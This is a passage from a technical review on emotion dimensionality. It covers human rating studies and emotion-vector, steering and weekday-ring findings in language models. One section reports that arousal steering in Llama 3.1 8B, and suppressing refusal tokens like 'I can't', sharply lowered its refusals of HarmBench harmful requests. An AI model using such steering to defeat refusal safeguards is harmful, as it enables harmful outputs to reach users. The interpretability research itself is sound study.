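After rescaling, the eigenvalues are about 1.89 and 0.11, so the Kaiser rule keeps one component. Canonical correlation keeps both, because it measures only whether a difference is consistent across the two halves, regardless of its size.

Factor analysis can also miss a reliable distinction. If viewers consistently report awe for certain videos, and awe is unrelated to the other 33 categories, the factor model puts awe in the remainder, ε, together with random error. Splitting the viewers into two groups and comparing their ratings separates the awe, which recurs in both groups, from the random error.

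*Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the split-half analysis found 24 to 26 dimensions. Cowen and Keltner's figure of 27 is the number of varieties of emotion they found across their different self-report methods.

They also found that the 34 categories largely predicted the ratings on the 14 scales, but that the scales left much of the variation in the categories unexplained. Part of this asymmetry was unavoidable, because weighted sums of 14 scales can produce at most 14 independent patterns, not 27. Still, if valence and arousal were enough to determine which emotion people reported, the scales should have predicted the categories much better.

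*The neural representation of visually evoked emotion is high-dimensional, categorical, and distributed* (Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of brain responses to emotional videos from the same research program. It too describes the responses as high-dimensional and organized by category.

### Did the answer options supply the categories?

In 2018, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues published a comment on the 27 categories, objecting mainly that participants had to answer using 34 categories the researchers had chosen. Agreement between the two halves then shows that people use these categories consistently, but not whether the categories exist. Barrett and colleagues recommended collecting ratings on continuous scales and analyzing them with a conventional method, such as keeping eigenvalues above 1. They also argued that a single label hides a lot of variation. Anger,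 for example, can be pleasant or unpleasant, and an angry person may be ready to attack or may feel defeated.

Cowen and Keltner (2018), in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, replied that canonical correlation is a method of discovery, because researchers don't specify how many dimensions to find or which categories belong together. They rejected the eigenvalue rule because it doesn't account for how reliably people report each category, and so can't detect that awe differs from every other category. They added that their critics had mistaken the 27 dimensions for 27 clusters.

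Both sides are partly right. The method could have returned five dimensions from 34 categories, so the answer options did not fix the result. But it can find only distinctions that the options allow, and it can't show that those distinctions are natural. If people sorted photographs of furniture into 34 types, such as stools, benches and armchairs, they would mostly agree, and the method would return close to 34 dimensions. That number would be a good count of the distinctions people make, but it wouldn't be evidence that furniture naturally divides into 34 kinds.

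Some participants described their emotions in their own words instead of using the list, which partly meets the objection. However, Cowen and Keltner had used the 34 categories to search for videos, so the list also influenced what everyone watched.

### What happens without the labels?

Azari, Feldman Barrett and colleagues tested on three datasets whether emotion categories would emerge without labels. For each dataset, they first trained a program on labeled examples and measured how often it correctly predicted the labels of new ones. They then used a clustering method that received no labels and estimated the number of groups itself.

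| Data | Labels | Accuracy with labels | Groups found without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans of 16 people imagining emotional scenes | fear, happiness, sadness | 46% (chance: 33%) | one to three per person |
| Heart measurements from 46 people in daily life | each person's three most common emotion words | 47% (above chance in a shuffling test) | different numbers for different people |
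| Cowen and Keltner's videos, rated on 14 scales | nine common emotion categories | 47% (chance: 11%) | three |

None of the groups corresponded clearly to the labels. In the brain data, eight of the 16 people had only one group. One of the three groups of videos mixed adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire.

These results are compatible because a measurement can help predict a label even when its values don't form separate groups. For example, height predicts whether an adult is a man or a woman better than chance, but adults' heights don't form two separate groups. Azari and colleagues write that the emotion categories might be real but hidden by noisy or incomplete measurements, or might not be the categories that best describe the data.

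Azari and colleagues also analyzed the yes-or-no answers behind the split-half result. Parallel analysis gave five components, while other rules gave more or gave no stopping point. A topic model, which identifies sets of categories that tend to occur together, gave no clear number either. They suggest that the data may have no unambiguous structure. Alternatively, parallel analysis may count large patterns shared by several categories and so leave out small but reliable differences.

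### Three dimensions and sixteen in the same ratings

*A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life* (Han and Adolphs, 2024) provides the clearest test of this explanation. Han and Adolphs showed new participants about 1,000 of Cowen and Keltner's videos and collected ratings on 28 scales, 23 of which were reliable enough to use. The scales included emotion words, general features such as valence, and less common questions, such as whether the same emotion could arise in many different situations.

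Six common rules for choosing how many factors to keep gave one, four or six. Han and Adolphs therefore fitted factors to half of the data and tested them on the other half, which supported two to four. The fourth factor was unstable when they removed some of the scales, so they kept three. Valence explained 41% of the variance the scales shared, arousal 24%, and a factor they call generalizability 15%.

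They then analyzed the ratings with principal preserved component analysis, which finds directions along which repeated ratings of the same videos agree. This time, 16 dimensions were statistically significant. The first three were almost identical to the three factors, with correlations of at least 0.98 in absolute value, so the two analyses differ mainly in whether they count the 13 smaller dimensions.

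Lin and colleagues, who include Han and Adolphs, call both approaches "defensible". They suggest that explained variance describes people's experience of emotion, while reliability describes the distinctions people make between emotion concepts. The evidence doesn't establish the first half of this interpretation, because the three dimensions and the 16 came from the same people's ratings of the same videos. Nothing in the data shows that the large dimensions belong to experience and the small ones only to concepts.

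### Clusters or gradients?

The number of dimensions and the presence of clusters are separate questions. Light switch positions have one dimension and two clusters, while human color vision has three dimensions and no gaps between the colors. Ekman's view implies clusters. Cowen and Keltner accept many dimensions but report continuous gradients, such as the one from anxiety through fear and horror to disgust.

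Han and Adolphs also found gradients. They used a clustering program to try to recover the 30 emotion categories that the videos were meant to evoke, but the agreement between its clusters and those categories was only 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even the best examples of the six basic emotions did not separate cleanly.

They also checked whether the distances between pairs of videos had more than one peak, as they might if some pairs lay within a cluster and others in different clusters, and found only one. This is weaker evidence than the failure of the clustering program, because with 30 clusters of equal size only about 3% of pairs would share a cluster, and a peak that small would be easy to miss.

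Averaging ratings across people could create false gradients, just as it can make a word that divides raters look neutral. But Han and Adolphs also collected over 10,000 ratings of people's own experiences during the COVID-19 pandemic. These ratings were not averaged across people, and they too showed gradients without clear clusters. Supporters of 27 dimensions and supporters of three agree, against Ekman, that emotions form gradients rather than clear clusters.

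### What separated the camps

The table shows how each count was made.

| Study | What people judged | Answers | Criterion | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fontaine and colleagues | emotion words | 144 features | adequate picture of similarities | 4 |
| Cowen and Keltner | 2,185 videos | yes or no to 34 categories | agreement between halves | 24–26 |
| Azari and colleagues | the same videos | the same answers | parallel analysis | 5 |
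| Han and Adolphs | about 1,000 of the videos | ratings on 23 scales | fit to new data, variance and stability | 3 |
| Han and Adolphs | the same videos | the same ratings | agreement between repeated ratings | 16 |

**Criterion.** Changing only the counting method reduces 24–26 dimensions to five in one dataset, and raises three to 16 in the other. When both teams counted reliable dimensions, their results were much closer, especially as a share of the maximum: 16 out of a possible 23 (70%) and 24–26 out of 34 (71–76%). Two datasets are too few to establish a rule, but this suggests that the number of reliable dimensions may depend heavily on the length of the list. A study with 60 well-chosen categories might find more than 27.

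Han and Adolphs found a dimension of generalizability because they asked about it, which most earlier studies had not done. When Han and Adolphs studied everyday experiences, they left out the scales most closely tied to this dimension, and the nearest equivalent they found was a weaker factor for how common and persistent an emotion was.

Similar emotions tend to be more strongly correlated when people rate every emotion on a scale than when they choose among emotion names. For example, if viewers rate three videos for fear and horror on a nine-point scale, and the average ratings are (8, 7), (7, 8) and (1, 1), the correlation between fear and horror is 0.97. If the same viewers can instead choose only the word that fits best, or neither, the results become (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the correlation is −0.5. Cowen and Keltner's participants could choose several categories, so the effect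 on their data was probably smaller.

Researchers mean different things by a "dimension" of emotion. Han and Adolphs's three factors summarize most of the shared variance, while Cowen and Keltner's dimensions are distinctions that people make reliably. Ekman claims that each of his six emotions is a biological program that causes a whole set of responses. Ratings alone cannot settle such a claim about causes. Lin and colleagues compare emotion with color vision, where people's judgments suggested three primary colors and biologists later found three types of cone cell in the retina. Researchers have not yet found a similar mechanism that would determine the number of dimensions for emotion.

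## What do emotion vectors in language models show?

In 2025 and 2026, several teams mapped emotions in the activations of language models and compared the maps with valence and arousal. Their conclusions range from a two-dimensional circle to a diffuse space with a participation ratio of about 17. Yet the two teams whose conclusions differed most used the same collection of labeled texts.

### The two largest axes in Claude

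Sofroniew and colleagues compared their vectors with a human study that shared 45 of their 171 emotion words. The first component correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasure, and the second at 0.66 with their ratings of arousal. With only 45 words, the second figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.80.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two quantities have in common. Human valence ratings therefore account for about 66% of the variation along the first component, which makes up 26% of the total, and arousal ratings account for about 44% of the variation along the second, which makes up 15%. Together, the two ratings account for about 24% of the variation among the emotion vectors. This estimate is rough because the correlations come from 45 words and the variance shares from 171. The ratings may also explain part of the smaller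 components, since arousal lies on a mixture of the second and third components in some layers.

The published shares also limit the participation ratio. It is highest if the other 168 components share the remaining 59% equally:

1 / (0.26² + 0.15² + 0.59²/168) = 10.8

The participation ratio is lowest if the remaining components are as large as possible. None can exceed the second component's 15%, so the minimum is 5.6, with three more components of 15% and one of 14%. This range is close to the one for Gemma 2 27B.

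The team also used k-means to divide the vectors into ten clusters. One contains joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and a third anger, hostility and frustration. These groups make sense, but k-means produces as many clusters as the analyst chooses, even if the vectors are spread continuously, so the clusters are not evidence of gaps between kinds of emotion.

Sofroniew and colleagues do not consider the geometry "particularly surprising". They expect that a simple text-embedding model would find a similar structure in the same stories, or even in the emotion words alone. They treat their result as a sanity check on the vectors. If they are right, the two axes reflect how people write about emotions, which Claude would have learned.

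Steering gives better evidence that the vectors affect Claude's behavior. The team had Claude choose between every pair of 64 activities and converted the choices into chess-style Elo scores. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across the 35 vectors tested, the more closely a vector's activation had tracked Claude's preferences before steering, the more steering with that vector changed those preferences (r = 0.85). But a preference score is a single number, so one shared direction, such as valence, could have produced all 35 effects.

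The vectors respond to whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, rather than measuring a lasting mood. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased activation of the "terrified" vector in later layers, although the user expressed no fear. The team also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, even when the speaker hid it. It worked on similar conversations, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content.

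### Axes fitted to 27 labels

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a two-dimensional plane organizes the emotion vectors, which form a circle within it. They used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labeled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token of each comment with that label and subtracted the average for neutral comments. They also asked each model to rate the 27 labels for valence and arousal on scales from −1 to 1.

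In Llama 3.1 8B, no single component had a correlation above 0.54 with the model's arousal ratings. Sun and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of components to the ratings while penalizing large weights. This raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.87 for arousal and from 0.89 to 0.97 for valence.

The arousal figure is hard to interpret because the team fitted and tested the axis on the same 27 labels. After centering, 27 vectors have 26 components. Even if the ratings were random numbers, an ordinary regression on k of these components would explain k/26 of their variance on average.

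| Components used | Variance explained by chance | Corresponding correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 77% | 0.88 |

The ridge penalty reduces this effect, but the paper doesn't give the number of components or the strength of the penalty. It also reports no test on labels left out of the fit. The 0.54 for a single component is less impressive than it seems, because comparing random ratings with all 26 components would give a best match of about 0.44 on average.

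Sun and colleagues also tested their axes against human ratings of 44,728 English words. At the best layer, the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, so the arousal axis explains about 5% of the variation in arousal ratings. They suggest that arousal depends on context, which single words lack. This is plausible, but an axis overfitted to 27 labels would also do badly on new words.

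They also refitted the axes using human ratings of the 27 labels instead of the model's own. The correlation for arousal rose from 0.87 to 0.95, which they take as evidence that the models rate emotions much as people do. The valence axes from the two sets of ratings were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities above 0.90 at every layer. For arousal, the paper reports only that the similarity stayed above 0.65, which allows the two axes to be almost 50 degrees apart. Because the arousal axis can turn this far when the ratings change, it is not a well-determined second dimension.

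### Do the vectors form a circle?

Sun and colleagues measured how circular the arrangement is by fitting a circle to the 27 points in the plane and dividing the points' average distance from its center by the standard deviation of those distances. Points exactly on a circle would have an infinite score. They reported scores of 4.08 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B.

We can compare these scores with a disc that has no hole in the middle. If points fill a disc of radius 1 evenly, their average distance from the center is 2/3 and the standard deviation is 1/√18, so the score is

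(2/3) × √18 = 2√2 = 2.83

Qwen3-14B scores slightly below this value and Qwen3-8B slightly above it. Llama's score matches that of an evenly filled ring whose hole has a little over a third of the ring's outer radius. So only Llama's result gives much evidence of a circle, and even a high score could also come from a few tight clusters at equal distances from the center.

The ratings do not cover a full circle either. Llama gave negative arousal ratings to only two of the 27 labels, sadness and disappointment. The regression measures arousal relative to the average rating of 0.51, so labels such as gratitude (0.42) and approval (0.35) also fall in the lower half of the plot, even though Llama rated them as fairly activated. GoEmotions has no labels for calm or sleepiness, which Russell's circle includes.

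### Steering along valence and arousal

Sun and colleagues also steered the models along both axes. They tested Llama on 130 emotionally neutral prompts, such as one about someone opening a letter, and used a separate model to score each response from 1 to 5 for valence and for arousal.

| Direction of steering | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| More pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
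| Less pleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| More aroused | negligible | +0.50 |
| Less aroused | negligible | −0.16 |

Steering along the valence axis clearly works in both directions. Steering along the arousal axis did not change valence, but steering toward pleasantness raised arousal about as much as the arousal axis itself did. The paper's conclusion that the two axes control separable aspects of emotion therefore holds only for steering along arousal. According to the paper, people also tend to rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant language as more arousing.

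Arousal steering also affected how often Llama refused requests. Llama normally refused 86.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. At a steering strength of 0.30, increasing arousal lowered the refusal rate to 59.5%, and decreasing arousal raised it to 93.5%. At 0.45, refusals fell to about 5%, but 29–71% of the arousal-steered responses were no longer normal for the model. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-14B, which needed about seven times the steering strength.

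As controls, the team steered along nine sets of random directions, three of them within the valence–arousal plane, and reported that none had much effect. This makes sense for directions outside the plane but is puzzling for those inside it. On average, a random direction in the plane has 64% of its length along the arousal axis, so steering along it should also change the refusal rate. The paper does not explain this discrepancy.

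Single emotion vectors raise a similar problem. Of the 27 labels, Llama gave excitement the highest arousal rating (0.93) and also rated it very pleasant. If the plane explained the effects of emotion vectors, adding the excitement vector should have reduced refusals. Instead, at a strength of 0.30, it raised the refusal rate from 86.5% to 93.8%. The vectors for joy, fear, anger, disgust and sadness also raised it. This may be because all six vectors contain whatever separates emotional from neutral text. Centering removes this shared part before PCA, so neither axis contains it, although it may affect behavior more than either axis does.

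Sun and colleagues attribute the effect of arousal on refusals to individual words. "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of Llama's refusals and in none of its other responses. When they stopped the model from updating its scores for 21 such tokens as it wrote, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, whereas doing the same to 21 random tokens had no effect. The arousal axis may therefore change refusals partly by making certain words more likely, rather than because the model treats refusing as a calm act. The team also measured an angle of 86.5 degrees between the plane and a direction that earlier researchers had found to control refusal, so this direction lies almost entirely outside the plane.

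### Seventeen dimensions for 20 emotions?

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, also used GoEmotions but estimated a very different dimensionality. They asked each model to name the emotion in a comment and kept the activations from its correct answers. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart and used its accuracy on new comments as the distance between them. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn these distances into positions. For 20 emotions in Gemma 2 9B, the participation ratio was about 17 out of a possible 19. For 16 emotions in Mistral 7B, it was about 9 to 14 out of a possible 15.

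The choice of distance could produce high ratios by itself. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, and Gemma's classifiers averaged more than 0.9 at every layer, so most distances must have been similar. Points that are all equally far apart form a simplex, which spans as many dimensions as the number of points allows.

For example, suppose 20 emotions are evenly spaced along a straight line, texts about each emotion scatter around its position with a standard deviation of 1, and every classifier is as accurate as possible. The participation ratio then depends on the gap between neighboring emotions.

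| Gap between neighbors | Accuracy for neighbors | Average accuracy | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 18.4 |

Position on the line is the only variable in this example, but the ratio comes close to its maximum. The share of Gemma's 17 that comes from this effect depends on its exact accuracies. Measurement error would raise the ratio further. For Gemma, the rarest emotion had only about 100 usable comments, so some classifiers were tested on about 40. On a test that small, the measured accuracy of a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.9 would typically be off by about 0.05.

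The selection of texts also raised the accuracies. Choi and Weber calculated distances only from the comments that Gemma classified correctly, about 19% of the total. The misclassified comments lay closer to the boundaries between emotions, so including them would have made the emotions overlap more.

Choi and Weber attribute the high ratio to noise and irrelevant variation, and don't claim that emotion has 17 dimensions. To find axes that stand out from this variation, they divided each eigenvalue by the next one and compared the results with those they got after shuffling the distances between pairs of emotions. The first eigenvalue stood out in 16 of Gemma's 42 layers, while chance would produce about two. They found no other consistent gap, so the test supports one dominant axis, which they describe as resembling valence, but doesn't single out a plane.

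They also repeated part of the analysis with cosine distances between average activations, which do not rely on classifiers. The map again placed similar emotions together and matched human ratings of valence and arousal. They report neither a participation ratio nor the eigenvalue test for these distances, so this check supports the map but not the estimated number of dimensions.

### A V with neutral at the bottom

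In Choi and Weber's maps, the emotions form a V, with neutral near the bottom, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Choi and Weber compare this with the V in human ratings, where arousal rises with the strength of a feeling.

But the V could also be a horseshoe like the one in US legislators' votes, because classifier accuracies level off too. In that case, valence alone would produce the V, with neutral at the bend because its valence is in the middle.

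Choi and Weber also used Isomap, which measures the distance between two points in short steps from neighbor to neighbor and can therefore straighten a curve. Isomap preserved neighborhoods much better than ordinary scaling in a one-dimensional map, but made little difference with two or more dimensions. This suggests that much of the arrangement follows a curved line, which is consistent with both explanations of the V. Comparing emotions with similar valence but different arousal, such as sadness and anger, would help distinguish the two explanations, because a horseshoe based on valence alone would put those emotions close together. The same V appeared in brain recordings from 123 people watching emotional videos, but those distances also came from classifier accuracies.

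If a model's activations follow the V-shaped curve, steering them from joy to anger by way of neutral should keep them close to activations the model normally produces, and so yield more coherent text than steering straight across. Choi and Weber tried both routes in Llama 3 70B and had three people rate the sentences. Steering greatly changed the emotional tone, with sentences steered toward joy scoring 7.3 out of 10 for pleasantness and those steered toward anger scoring 1.1. But the angry sentences were mostly garbled profanity, and they scored about the same for coherence by either route, 2.4 out of 10 by way of neutral and 2.5 directly. This result doesn't clearly support the curve.

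### Do other models have the same axes?

Van der Ben and colleagues replicated the work in two small open models, and their valence results match those from Claude only at some layers. Sofroniew's team mostly reports results from a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude. At the same relative depth in Apertus-8B, the first component correlates with valence at 0.57 or 0.69, depending on who wrote the stories. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaks at an earlier layer and is at most 0.10 at this depth.

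These vectors are also noisier than Claude's, because van der Ben's team used nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200. When Apertus generated its own stories, its valence direction changed so much between layers that the team suspects the direction may be noise.

In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) used neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, so that the texts would differ mainly in emotion. They applied PCA to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and interpreted the first four components as valence, dominance or control, approach versus avoidance, and arousal. None of the other studies found arousal last. This order is closer to Fontaine's results for emotion words, where control also came before arousal.

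However, Reichman and colleagues named the components from the emotions at each end and did not compare the components with human ratings. By their descriptions, happiness and fear are on opposite sides of all four components, so several of the names could be swapped. They call the third component approach versus avoidance because excitement and happiness score high on it and anger and fear score low, but anger can also make a person ready to attack, which is a form of approach.

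The order of the emotions along each of the first three components was fairly stable across layers, with average rank correlations of 0.87, 0.83 and 0.80. This is good evidence that the components are stable features of the model's response to these texts, but it does not support one set of names over another. Reichman and colleagues used 40 dimensions to steer the model toward a chosen emotion. They trained a separate module for each target emotion, which raised the share of English texts that the model classified as that emotion from 9% to 83%. They did not compare this with steering in only two or four dimensions, so it isn't clear how many of the 40 were necessary.

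Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* reports that Llama 3.1 8B mirrors the valence–arousal model, but its evidence is a plot of six emotions. The plot uses UMAP, which is designed to keep neighboring points together and can distort larger distances. None of the six emotions is both calm and pleasant, so the plot cannot show whether Llama arranges emotions in a full circle.

### Are models' emotion concepts more categorical than people's?

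An emotion vector is an average over many texts, so it does not show how widely situations vary within one emotion. Two models could have the same fear vector and the same anger vector even if the two emotions overlapped heavily in one model and were completely separate in the other.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) studies this variation through models' answers instead of their activations. People and eight language models answered 17 questions about each of 270 everyday situations, such as how pleasant it was, how much effort it required and who was responsible. Each situation is tied to one of 15 emotions. The answers make each situation a point with 17 coordinates and each emotion a cloud of 14 to 25 points.

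The models' clouds were smaller and farther apart than the human ones. A classifier that predicted the emotion from the 17 answers had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.26 for people and 0.63 to 0.80 for the models. The difference remained when the prompt no longer named the emotion, although the models' clouds moved closer together and became more varied. Answers about an emotion also varied less between models than between groups of people.

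Some of the human variation is disagreement between raters. The paper averages answers from about 3.7 people per situation. These averages have a reliability of 0.44, so more than half of their variance comes from which people happened to answer. This noise spreads out the human clouds and makes them harder to classify. According to the paper, the main differences remain after controlling for it, and the raters also differed from one another in consistent ways.

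Describing the answers of people and models took a similar number of dimensions, no more than about six for each. The models therefore appear more categorical because emotions overlap less in their answers, not because those answers have more dimensions. This result concerns answers to 17 chosen questions, so it does not establish that activations have six dimensions or that emotions form separate clusters inside a model.

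### Which claims agree?

Component-level results are much more consistent across studies for valence than for arousal. The table includes Hollowell's replication and gives correlations with human ratings unless otherwise noted.

| Study | Model | Emotions | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | first component, 0.81 | second component, 0.66 |
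| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 171 | first component, 0.72 | second component, 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 171 | first component, up to 0.76 | second component, up to 0.45 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | first component, 0.89 (model's own ratings) | no single component above 0.54 (model's own ratings) |
| Reichman and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 9, including neutral | first component (by inspection) | fourth component (by inspection) |

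In every row of the table, valence lies mainly on the largest component, at least at the layers the researchers highlight. This holds for stories and Reddit comments, for averages over many tokens and single last tokens, and for lists of nine to 171 emotions, so it is unlikely to come from one team's method. In steering experiments, moving activations along a valence axis also changes the tone of the text in the expected direction.

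Arousal is present in several models, but its position and strength depend on the model, the stories and the emotion list. Two studies of Llama 3.1 8B differ on whether a single component represents it. The evidence for a circle is even weaker, because it depends on a fitted arousal axis and on a score that, for one of the three models, a filled disc could also have produced.

None of the studies shows that two dimensions are enough. In Claude and Gemma 2 27B, more than half of the variance among the emotion vectors lies outside the first two components. Choi and Weber's ratio of 17 is not a reliable count of dimensions either, because their distances could give a high ratio even for points on a single line. The teams counted dimensions by different criteria, so one team's total is not evidence for or against another's. The studies all support one large valence axis and an unknown number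 of smaller ones, of which arousal is the best documented.

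## Does the model compute with the dimensions that the analysis finds?

A shape in activation space can be real and stable without the model using it to compute anything. For example, Karkada and colleagues found that word co-occurrence alone can produce a circle of months. To learn whether a model uses a shape, researchers have to change the activations and observe what happens. Several teams have done this with the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle in calendar order.

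### When is a plane more than two directions?

Many interpretability researchers had assumed that a model represents each concept along a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argued that some concepts need at least a plane. They therefore needed a way to tell a truly two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features that happen to share a plot. They call a feature reducible if some rotation of the axes splits it into parts that meet one of two conditions:

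- **Separable:** the parts are statistically independent. The latitude and longitude of places come close to this, since knowing one says little about the other.
- **Mixture:** some of the points lie on a line or other lower-dimensional set, and the rest lie elsewhere. If every breed of dog had its own direction, a text about poodles would activate the poodle direction and leave the beagle direction at zero.

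A circle meets neither condition. Its two coordinates depend on each other however we rotate the axes. For example, if a point on a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin has a horizontal position of 1, its vertical position must be 0. Also, no straight line contains more than two of the circle's points.

Real activations are too noisy to fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, meaning how much one coordinate reveals about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie in a narrow band around any one straight line. On each side of the line, the band extends 10% of the points' typical distance from it. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

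These scores don't show whether the points fill the circle. The best band holds about 22% of the points for an evenly filled ring, 29% (two of seven) for seven exact dots on a ring, and at least 50% for two separate directions that are active equally often. The mixture index therefore distinguishes a filled ring from two separate directions much better than from seven dots.

The team searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders, networks that express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary directions in GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by the two scores. The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. The circles were usually clearest on the second and third components. The first component measured intensity, which sets the radius of the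 circle, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

### Writing a different day into the activations

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical, so they also tested whether models use the ring. They gave three models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29, and GPT-2 answered eight, when guessing among the seven days would average seven. GPT-2 also has the ring, so having one does not mean that a model can calculate with it.

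In the two larger models, the team fitted a weighted sum that converts the first five principal components into a position on the circle:

day d → (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

At the token for the day, they overwrote these two coordinates with those of another day. They also replaced the rest of the activation, which might hold a copy of the original day, with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

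Two dimensions are therefore nearly enough for these models to identify the day in a question, even though seven weekdays can span six. This is partly because a later layer can score each day by a weighted sum that equals the cosine of the angle between that day and the activation. The correct day scores highest, at 1, and its neighbors score 0.62. If the activation also contained the two faster pairs of waves at equal strength, the correct day would score 3 and every other day −0.5. The additional dimensions would make neighboring days easier to tell apart, but a model could identify the correct day without them.

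The experiment doesn't show that a model relies only on the plane when the rest of the activation is intact. An intact activation may represent the day in several forms, and the model may use all of them.

### Does anything lie between Monday and Tuesday?

If the seven days lie on a continuous ring, the positions between them should also have meaning. For example, the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should represent a time such as midnight. Engels and colleagues tested this by giving Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The activations shifted slightly toward Sunday for the early phrase and slightly toward Tuesday for the late one, as expected if the ring is continuous.

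Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, offered more evidence for continuity. They asked Llama 3.1 8B weekday questions and averaged its activations at layer 28 of 32 for each correct answer. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages and a second curve to the model's outputs, treating each set of probabilities for the seven days as a point. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when they measured the activation distances in a straight line.

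The team then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted steadily through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbors. The team also measured how far the outputs were from the curve of natural outputs, which gave 0.34 for the curved path and 0.93 for the straight one.

They also searched for activations that would produce outputs along the natural curve. The resulting path matched the activation curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42.

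These results show that steering along the curve works better than steering along a straight line, but they provide less evidence about continuity. The curve follows the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so steering from Monday to Thursday should produce those days in order even if the arcs between them mean nothing. Only the arcs between neighboring days are informative, and at layer 28 the model's next-word scores are already close to weighted sums of the activation. Suppose the difference between the scores for Monday and Tuesday falls steadily from 4 to −4 along an arc. If we ignore the other days, Monday's probability at five evenly spaced points is 98%, 88%, 50%, 12% and 2%. The probability changes smoothly even though no point on the arc represents a time between the two days. Goodfire's *Manifold Steering*, a plain-language account of the experiment, describes the natural outputs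 as seven clusters in a rough circle.

### Seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, repeated the steering much earlier in the same model, at layer 2. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the activation for the day around a curve fitted in the same way. The model's behavior hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between, giving seven steps. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother change. On Wurgaft and colleagues' prompts, they again found steps when they steered the weekday token at layer 2 and a smooth change when they steered the answer position at layer 28. The smoothness therefore depends on where the researcher intervenes.

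Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity, or how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. Earlier studies had found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity. Gupta and colleagues found seven such regions around the ring, one at each day, extending inward and outward like the spokes of a wheel.

The strength of this pattern depends on the direction of the change. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

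| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes in all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

For changes in all directions, the contrast is slight in Llama and almost absent in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues add that researchers don't yet know why these insensitive regions exist or whether they reliably mark natural activations. Sensitivity on the arcs could also be high because the fitted curve runs through places that a better curve would avoid. When the team excluded the names of the days from the outputs, the seven peaks shrank but remained, so only part of the effect came from the model's scores for those words.

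To test more directly what the arcs might represent, the team gave Llama sentences that combined a clock time with a day. If the ring represented time continuously, a time near midnight should move the activation about 26 degrees from the middle of its day, which is half the average gap between neighboring days. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while the gaps ranged from 44 to 60 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Clock time mostly varied along a separate axis, at 88 degrees to the weekday plane.

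Llama then completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering up to halfway toward a neighboring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steering by the same amount off the ring, along the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This experiment indicates that Llama represents the time of day outside the ring.

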